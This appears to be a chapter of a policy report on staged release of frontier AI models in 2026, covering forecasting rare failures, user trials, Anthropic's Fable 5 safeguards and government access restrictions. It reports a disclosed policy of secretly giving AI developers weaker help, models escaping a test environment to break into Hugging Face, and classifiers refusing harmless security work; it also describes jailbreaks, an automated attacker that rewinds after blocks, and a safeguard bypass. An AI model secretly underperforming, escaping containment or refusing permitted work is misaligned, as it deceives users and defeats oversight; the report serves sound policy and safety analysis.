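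Counting requests makes more sense for failures that depend on how someone words a question. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict such failures from a small test. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a request that gets a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries will probably look safe in a single test. If users send 10,000 requests like this, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99.99%.

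Jones and colleagues therefore estimated the probability *p* that each test request produces the harmful behaviour, and converted it to a score, −log(−log *p*). The highest score expected among *n* requests rises roughly linearly with log *n*. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to predict the highest score among many more requests.

In misuse tests of one forecasting method, 86% of the forecasts for 90,000 requests were within a factor of ten of the true risk, though each was based on only 900 requests. The method underestimated the risk from the worst request about a third of the time, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

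The method assumes that later requests will resemble the ones in the test, and the simulated attackers did not adapt when the model refused. Jones and colleagues note that beta test data can help make the test requests realistic but cannot account for changes in what people ask over time. A company can use the method to adjust for a larger number of requests, but not for a different kind of user.

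### Who takes part

A trial with trusted users shows almost nothing about how common attackers are among the public, because the company chose people who probably wouldn't do harm. It also doesn't show how often attackers would succeed, because nobody in the trial is attacking.

Trusted users can still test most other things, including whether the model is useful, where it fails, and how often its safeguards interrupt honest work. These events are common enough for a small group to measure. For example, if the safeguards interrupt 50 of 1,000 sessions, the true rate is probably between about 4% and 6%, provided the sessions are typical. The group needs to include security testers and biologists, or the company will underestimate how often the safeguards interrupt their work.

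A trial also tests safeguards only if they are switched on. Members of Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview for two months before Anthropic launched Fable 5 with its new classifiers. Their work showed what a model of this class could do, but it did not test whether those classifiers would stop an attacker.

A company can learn more about misuse from a small group of untrusted users than from trusted ones, especially if it picks them at random from a waiting list. Spam and other ordinary rule-breaking may well be common enough to appear among a few thousand people. Serious attackers are less likely to reveal themselves. People who know they are being watched may behave better during the trial than after it, and someone with a good jailbreak has a reason to save it until the company has a million users to monitor instead of 1,000.

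A small trial may include few or no attackers, so companies can pay people to attack the model, a practice called red-teaming. This measures how hard an attack is, but not how many members of the public will attempt one.

### The DALL·E 2 preview

OpenAI found some misuse during its trial of the image generator DALL·E 2. By 18 May 2022, about a month after the trial began, users had created more than three million images (Jang, 2022, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*). OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly. Reviewers confirmed that about 30% of the flagged images broke the rules, and OpenAI closed the accounts responsible.

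So reviewers confirmed a violation in at most one in about 6,700 of these images. This rate was more useful to OpenAI than a count of zero, because OpenAI could use it to estimate how much work a larger service would create. By September, users were making over two million images a day. If they had downloaded or shared every image and the rates had stayed the same, OpenAI would have had up to 1,000 flags and 300 confirmed violations a day. About 70% of flags in the preview were false alarms, which was a good reason to keep human reviewers.

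The figures don't show how many violations OpenAI missed. They also leave out images that users made but neither downloaded nor shared. And OpenAI had asked early users not to share photorealistic images with faces, so the preview was a poor test of what people would do without that restriction.

By May, OpenAI had improved its text filters and adjusted its system for detecting violations. It then began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list, and hoped to speed up as it learned more. Early users also reported biased images. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the company used these reports to develop and test a technique for making pictures of people more diverse. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after OpenAI applied the technique.

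In July OpenAI opened a paid beta, which let it admit over a million people, according to its timeline. At 1,000 people a week, it could have admitted only about 10,000 from the waiting list by then, so the beta made the service roughly 100 times larger. In September it removed the waiting list. OpenAI said it could do this because learning from real use had helped it make its filters more robust and build new ways to detect and respond to misuse.

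The preview justifies the weekly intake better than the jump to a million. If a trial has no incidents of some kind, then by the rule of three there could still be about three in the next group of the same size, or about 300 in a group 100 times larger. OpenAI could probably cope with 300 offensive pictures of a kind it had not seen before, but a company could not accept the same risk of 300 attacks on hospitals.

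### What Anthropic tested before releasing Fable 5

Anthropic could not learn about serious hacking by waiting to see how often it happened. It went from about 200 organisations using Mythos Preview to releasing Fable 5 to everyone on 9 June 2026, with only some early customers getting access in between. It justified this with new safeguards and with testing by people who tried to break them.

The main safeguard against hacking works in two stages. A small classifier checks Fable 5's internal activations on all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a separate language model. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block the request. On most of Anthropic's services, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

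Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by its own automated systems, with an emphasis on long tasks. In one test, Fable 5 had to write exploits for V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns, according to the system card, the technical report Anthropic published with the model. The test did not include any effort to avoid detection.

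The bug bounty of about 1,000 hours was a more realistic test, but it gave limited evidence about Fable 5 because participants were attacking Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had fitted with very similar safeguards. They made about 100,000 attempts and found no universal jailbreak, though two jailbreaks worked on individual tasks. A private competition on Fable 5 received only 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded.

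By the rule of three, if none of 2,000 submissions succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as one in 667. An attacker with automated tools could make far more attempts than that. Anthropic acknowledged that participants had no API access, so they could not automate their attacks on a large scale, and that they could not rewind a conversation after a block.

Skill may matter more than the number of attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute took only a few hours to find a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not to complete a long attack reliably. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model. It warned against using these times to measure how strong the safeguards were, because it had spent much of the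 period adapting its methods to long tasks.

Other testers had mixed results. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, used Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. It had developed the method against an earlier version of the safeguards and took five days to adapt it to the final one. Another company, 10a Labs, tried for about 20 hours to get the model to write ransomware and failed.

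Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns on a task and go back whenever it was blocked. It completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, and 57% with Opus 4.8 under its ordinary safeguards. Some of the tasks were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server, so the 5% it completed with Fable 5 may not be very dangerous.

Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The results broadly support this for long attacks, though not for single questions. That goal is modest because a determined criminal can spend more than a few days, so the launch also depended on Anthropic noticing attacks and updating the safeguards in time. Etay Maor, of the security company Cato Networks, described such protections as "speed bumps rather than barricades" in SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released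 to public*.

### The first three days of general use

Security researchers immediately complained about false alarms. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads an offensive security research team at IBM, wrote that Fable 5 rejected even harmless tasks such as reading a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, found that asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. Anthropic had warned that the classifiers were too strict, but a trial with a few dozen security researchers would probably have revealed how badly the classifiers interfered with ordinary security work.

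The launch also provoked a reaction that usage data from a trial might well have missed. Anthropic had disclosed in the system card that Fable 5 would give less effective help to people developing advanced language models, without telling them when this happened. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours, after an angry response. These requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8. Because people can probe a visible safeguard, Anthropic also had to make this one broader, which meant more false alarms.

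A hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after launch. Anthropic replied that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company also reviewed recent use and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce truly dangerous material. The review covered a few days at most, and Anthropic could find only what it knew how to look for.

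A report by Amazon researchers had much greater consequences, including a government order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 on 12 June. The researchers had found prompts that got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models. Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

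Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, a security expert, read research Anthropic had given her on bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. She said the researchers had asked for a review of code with known flaws, then used a manual, multi-step process to get scripts for testing the patches. She considered this ordinary defensive work, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter that called for an end to the restrictions and made a similar argument about other models.

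Anthropic explains the episode with what it calls a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak unlocks those before any dangerous ones. Fable 5 had a larger margin than any earlier Anthropic model. According to Anthropic, Amazon's method unlocked only requests within that margin.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that this bypass did little to help attackers, but it does not show that the next one will be as harmless. The bypass should not have been a great surprise, because the AI Security Institute's tests had revealed this kind of weakness before the launch, when it got answers about finding and exploiting flaws. But Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious the weakness was.

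Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

The new classifier probably did more to restore confidence than to prevent attacks. Requests it blocks go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found could identify the same flaws. The 99% figure also applies to one known technique, so it does not predict how well the classifier will handle a new one. Anthropic later relaxed part of the restriction by allowing Fable 5.1 users to look for flaws in source code, according to that model's system card.

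### What would justify a larger group?

The evidence a company needs depends on which users it plans to add. The table sets out one reasonable sequence.

| Stage | What it can test | Evidence that would justify moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted users | Usefulness, ordinary faults and, with safeguards on, false alarms | Most honest work gets through, including security and biology |
| Paid attackers | How long skilled people need to get past the safeguards | Attacks take longer than the company needs to detect and stop them |
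| Small untrusted cohort | Common misuse and the reviewers' workload | Reviewers catch realistic test attacks and could handle the flags from a larger group |
| Gradual intake | Whether misuse and false alarms change as new kinds of users join | Rates stay stable over several intakes |
| General release | New jailbreaks and very rare users | The company continues only while it can repair failures quickly or withdraw the model |

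A company can learn much more from the rule of three by running test attacks than by waiting for real ones. Its staff can carry out attacks from ordinary-looking accounts without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers catch 60 out of 60, the company can be fairly confident that they would miss no more than 5% of similar attacks. If they catch 300 out of 300, the bound falls to 1%. This doesn't require thousands of users, but real attackers may use methods that the staff did not think of.

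The rule also helps a company decide how quickly to expand. After a trial with no incidents, a group twice as large could have about six incidents, and one ten times as large could have about 30. The company should be able to cope with that many before it expands. These estimates assume that the new users resemble the old ones, so the first untrusted group after a trusted one should be much smaller than the rule alone would allow.

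Companies also need to decide in advance which incidents should stop an expansion. After the Amazon report, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a way to score jailbreaks. It would consider how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, if Anthropic's tests are right. A company might be justified in continuing to expand access while it fixes a low-scoring jailbreak, but a high score would be a reason to stop.

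If even one incident would be unacceptable, a trouble-free trial with a few hundred users cannot justify general release. The company would need good evidence that skilled attackers fail, or that the public version gives them little they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic made the second argument about hacking with Fable 5, whose classifiers were meant to leave users with roughly the abilities of Opus 4.8. But that argument holds only while the classifiers work, so general release still depended on how well they resisted attack.

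## Who chooses the first users, and what does it cost those left out?

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who got their most powerful models first. That month, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of a third. The government has since set up a "trusted partner" programme that gives some organisations early access, but it has not published who the partners are or how it chooses them.

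### The order of 2 June

On 2 June, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which tells federal agencies to design a voluntary process with AI companies within 60 days. Under the order, a company can ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of hacking abilities. The company can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the company and the government choose together.

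The order lists secure innovation and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure as the purposes of early access, but it sets no criteria for choosing partners. It does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models, so a company can refuse to take part. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a hospital that isn't chosen cannot use the order to demand a reason.

The order's 30-day limit on the government's own access was a compromise. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. The order doesn't say how long trusted partners may have a model before the public gets it, so that stage could last for months.

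### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, a US government directive barred all foreign nationals from both models. US export controls can cover sharing technology with foreigners inside the country as well as sending it abroad, and this directive covered both. It applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*.

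The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic worked out that the concern was the bypass Amazon researchers had found in Fable 5's safeguards. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

An AI company usually knows a customer's email address, payment details and rough location, none of which shows nationality. A passport check would show it, but Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Wybitul estimates that an identity check costs $2 or less, but checking 100 million people could still cost nearly $200 million, and nobody could finish the checks in an evening. Business customers would be even harder to check, because Anthropic would have to verify every employee who used the model, including those who used it through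 other software.

Mythos 5 had far fewer users, and the government eventually let Anthropic restore access to it for a set of approved US organisations on 26 June. Approving organisations is much quicker than checking each person's passport, though many American organisations employ foreign nationals.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was still available only to the approved US organisations. Anthropic was negotiating with the government over when Glasswing's remaining members, in the US and abroad, could use it. The directive did not affect Anthropic's older models, which limited the harm.

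Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model with so many users. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases. This argument is convincing because no company can currently rule out narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but it wanted that power to come from a law that set out a clear and fair process based on technical facts.

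### OpenAI's approved customers

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. One of Axios' sources said the government made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards.

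OpenAI agreed. It released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners on 26 June, the day the government approved the partial return of Mythos 5 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*).

Accounts differ on how much say the government had. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI said publicly only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI sent the government names and the government gave feedback.

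In practice the difference may have been small. Two weeks earlier, the government had forced a rival to take its best models offline, so OpenAI had good reason to treat any objection to a customer as a refusal.

OpenAI complied but made its disagreement public. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* described the arrangement as a short-term step that should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It also reported that Sol did not reach OpenAI's threshold for critical cyber risk. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some components of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working attack unaided. The government evidently wanted caution at a level of ability below the one OpenAI calls critical, but it has not specified that lower level.

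The public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, after a 13-day wait. In *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, Stan (2026) called it the first leading US model cleared through a government access process.

### Who is a trusted partner?

In July the government seemed about to take over the choice of users altogether. The CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited an unnamed source who expected that companies would need explicit government approval for their partners in programmes like Glasswing and Daybreak. A source also said that Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws, would let the White House decide which companies could use new models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, and said that their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

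The June order gives the clearinghouse no such power. Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. Later events also suggest that companies still admit most users themselves. In the Cyber Verification Program, which has covered Mythos models since October, Anthropic mentions a government review for only one of the three tiers.

The government finished its framework for the voluntary process by the start of August and told companies it would not publish it. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports some of the contents. The framework exempts models with published weights and applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed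 logs of who uses it.

Even the companies that took part in the discussions were "essentially relying on memory" of what the framework said, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry didn't know who the trusted partners were, and that nobody outside the process could tell whether foreign governments might qualify. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests that membership may be among "the hottest tickets in corporate America", but companies that want it don't know how to apply.

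It is hard to tell which of the autumn's models went through the programme. The NSA has a key role in the testing, but its deputy director did not name the participating companies when he discussed it in August (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak and planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT users and developers within days. The short gap doesn't rule out a government review, because under the order the 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model.

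There is clearer evidence that the government still tries to influence who gets models early. In late September, Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that officials wanted to ensure US systems were secure before the companies shared models with partners abroad. Delaying British testers' access could harm Americans too. Britain's AI Security Institute found weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and it would have less time to find weaknesses in later models if it received them late.

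The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

### What does a delay achieve?

The case for restricting access is that it gives testers time to find weaknesses in the safeguards and defenders time to patch software. Government involvement can also help, because an agency like the NSA may know things a company doesn't, such as which methods foreign spies are using, and it does not lose sales when a launch is late. Without some outside check, a company under pressure from competitors would decide alone whether its safeguards were good enough.

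The delays of 2026 were long enough for useful testing. OpenAI planned two more weeks of attacks by human testers during the GPT-5.6 preview. It also wanted to learn whether its safeguards let honest users finish ordinary work. Even 20 partners could help show this if they used the model heavily.

But 13 days is far too short for patching, which takes about eleven weeks on the figures given earlier. A defender who found a flaw on the first day of the preview would probably still have been unprotected when the public got the model. The delay could help with patching only if the public version's safeguards kept attackers from using the same abilities.

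Astra's September release had the same problem. OpenAI considered Astra its first model to cross the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and at first limited it to businesses so they could deal with vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). A few days would not have been enough for that. The longer restriction was probably more important. OpenAI planned to limit the model's most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers even after general release, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

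Altman criticised Anthropic's approach to releasing Mythos, and OpenAI has since adopted much of it, most recently with GPT-6 Cyber. This makes his criticism less persuasive, but it is consistent with OpenAI's complaint about the GPT-5.6 preview, which was that a government process decided who could use a general-purpose model. GPT-6 Cyber is a specialised hacking model, and OpenAI itself chose to restrict it.

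### Defenders without access

Restricting access leaves out some people who would have used the model to protect themselves. Even the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, reportedly had no access to Mythos Preview at first, although a bank and several technology companies did. The June order directs CISA to help federal agencies, states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These are sensible choices because such organisations are important to the public and often have little money for security. But the order doesn't specify how many will get a model or when.

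In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate because the leading US models refused too much of the work, according to a letter from five senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Safeguards caused this problem, not a government order. A company under attack can't wait two days for Anthropic to approve its application, let alone wait for an invitation to a programme with no published entry requirements.

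The same would be true of many defenders in a crisis. One remedy would be to approve organisations such as hospitals and software platforms before they need the model. That would lengthen the list of approved organisations and give attackers more accounts to try to steal.

### Large firms and small ones

Restrictions can also affect competition among AI companies and among their customers. The effect on customers was probably larger in 2026. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from April, while security firms that Anthropic had not invited could not apply for a Mythos model until October. During those six months, the invited firms could learn what the model did well and use it to improve their own products. A small competitor had to use public models whose safeguards blocked some of its work.

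Anthropic had a reasonable argument for choosing this way, because fixing a large firm's product protects more people. That is a weaker argument for making small firms wait half a year. Letting every qualified firm apply would have been fairer, but Anthropic would have needed more staff to vet the applicants, and every extra member would have increased the risk of a leak.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups argue that secrecy helps the largest developers. In a letter to the president, they warn that a framework shared only with those companies could distort the market and let them shape the rules in their own favour. The signatories range from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right.

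Reports differ on how many small developers the White House consulted. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) says the White House largely left out smaller and open-source companies. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) says a variety of smaller companies attended the August meeting.

The direct harm to small developers may be limited for now, because the framework covers only state-of-the-art models and most small developers don't have one. But a company whose next model might qualify can't plan for a delay of up to 30 days, or build the secure environment the review requires, if it hasn't seen the rules. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) also reports an industry worry that firms that weren't briefed may stay out of the voluntary process because they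 know too little about it. In that case, the secrecy would also keep officials from seeing some of the models they wanted to test.

Favouritism is harder to assess. Without published criteria or a way to appeal, an official could reward a friendly company or punish an unfriendly one, and outsiders could not show that it had happened. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was turning existing legal powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has made a similar criticism.

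The Pentagon's role makes this a practical worry. It affirmed its ban on Mythos the day OpenAI released Astra. The NSA, whose director decides which models the framework covers, is part of the Pentagon. That doesn't show that anyone treated Anthropic unfairly in June. The government restricted both Anthropic and OpenAI that month, citing their models' hacking abilities in both cases. But Anthropic received a binding order with no notice, while OpenAI got a request it could discuss in advance. Part of the reason may be that Fable 5 was already on sale when the government learned of the bypass. With published criteria, outsiders could judge whether that explains the whole difference.

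### Users outside the United States

Foreign customers had the least protection in June. A European power company could have passed all of Anthropic's checks and still lost access to Mythos 5 because of a decision in Washington that neither company could appeal. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that several countries at the G7 summit that week were already discussing "tech sovereignty", meaning less dependence on American companies. They also recognised that they couldn't ignore the world's leading models and use only their own.

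The US government's preference for securing American systems first is understandable, and it gives foreigners some protection too. When an American partner finds a flaw in Windows or Linux, the patch protects everyone who installs it. A foreign power company's own control software doesn't benefit in this way, because no American partner is likely to examine it.

The five senators argue that sudden restrictions could also push customers towards Chinese models, which are cheap and easy to get. A bank that builds its fraud detection around a US model needs to know that the model will still be available next week. The senators cite one Chinese AI company's share price, which roughly doubled after the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but share prices move for many reasons, so this is weak evidence on its own.

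Better evidence came in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. CNBC reported that the model had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. As alternatives come closer to matching US models, restricting access to the US models does less to keep dangerous abilities from attackers, and honest customers can switch more easily. David Sacks, the White House's former head of AI policy, warned in response to Kimi K3 that the rest of the world would not play by American rules "if we bog ourselves down".

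This objection applies less to a short review than to an unpredictable one. Few customers would change suppliers because a new model came out two weeks late. Losing a model they already use, with no warning and no date for its return, would give them a much stronger reason to keep a Chinese model as a backup.

### Published criteria, appeals and time limits

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign voluntarily, leaves the choice of first users to the company. It lists phased access as an example of a safety measure but does not require it. It also doesn't say who should get access first or offer an appeal to those left out. It does give companies a recognised reason to restrict a model.

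American proposals concentrate on the government's part in the decision.

| Source | Criteria | Reply or appeal | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Classified test, with no published rule for choosing partners | No enforceable rights | Up to 30 days for government access, and none for the partner stage |
| Draft order of May | No figure or rule reported | None reported | Up to 90 days for government access |
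| Some industry officials | None reported | None reported | 14 days |
| Five senators | Public standards for imposing, narrowing and lifting restrictions | Notice, a chance to submit evidence, and reconsideration or appeal | Published timelines, with no number of days |
| Coalition of 28 groups | Publish the framework, except for parts that must stay secret | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Anthropic | Clear rules in law that apply equally to all leading developers | A fair, transparent process, with no specific appeal | Not addressed |

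The government has a fair reason to keep its tests secret, because a company could train a model to do badly on questions it had seen. That reason doesn't apply to the criteria for choosing partners. The criteria IAPS suggests, such as how many people depend on an organisation and how well it can protect the model, would give little help to an attacker, and publishing them would let rejected applicants see what to improve.

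Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends choosing which developers to review, rather than which models. The abilities of today's systems depend on the model, the software around it and the computing power it uses, so testing the model alone may miss what a customer can do with it. A list of developers would also be easier to publish than a classified score. But a new company might build a dangerous model before being added to the list.

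An appeal would have to be fast to be useful, because the whole suspension in June lasted 18 days, less time than many courts need to schedule a hearing. The government could instead act first in an emergency and then show the company its evidence within a day or two. Anthropic says it initially received only verbal evidence of the bypass, and an exchange of evidence at that point might have shown sooner how little the bypass added to what weaker models could do. The senators also want the government to explain how it tells an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk, which would have been the main point in dispute.

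A 14-day testing limit seems long enough to find many serious weaknesses, judging by how quickly the AI Security Institute made progress against Fable 5. But the institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model, and a more capable model may need more time. The government could start with a short limit and allow one extension if testers explain in writing what they still need to find out. A limit on the partner stage would matter more to people waiting for access, but none of the proposals in the table includes one.

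Most of these proposals would protect AI companies better than they would protect users. The senators ask what remedies "affected companies" have, which seems to mean developers. A small security firm left off the government's list would still have no one to appeal to, while a firm that Anthropic rejects can at least read the requirements and reapply after seven days.
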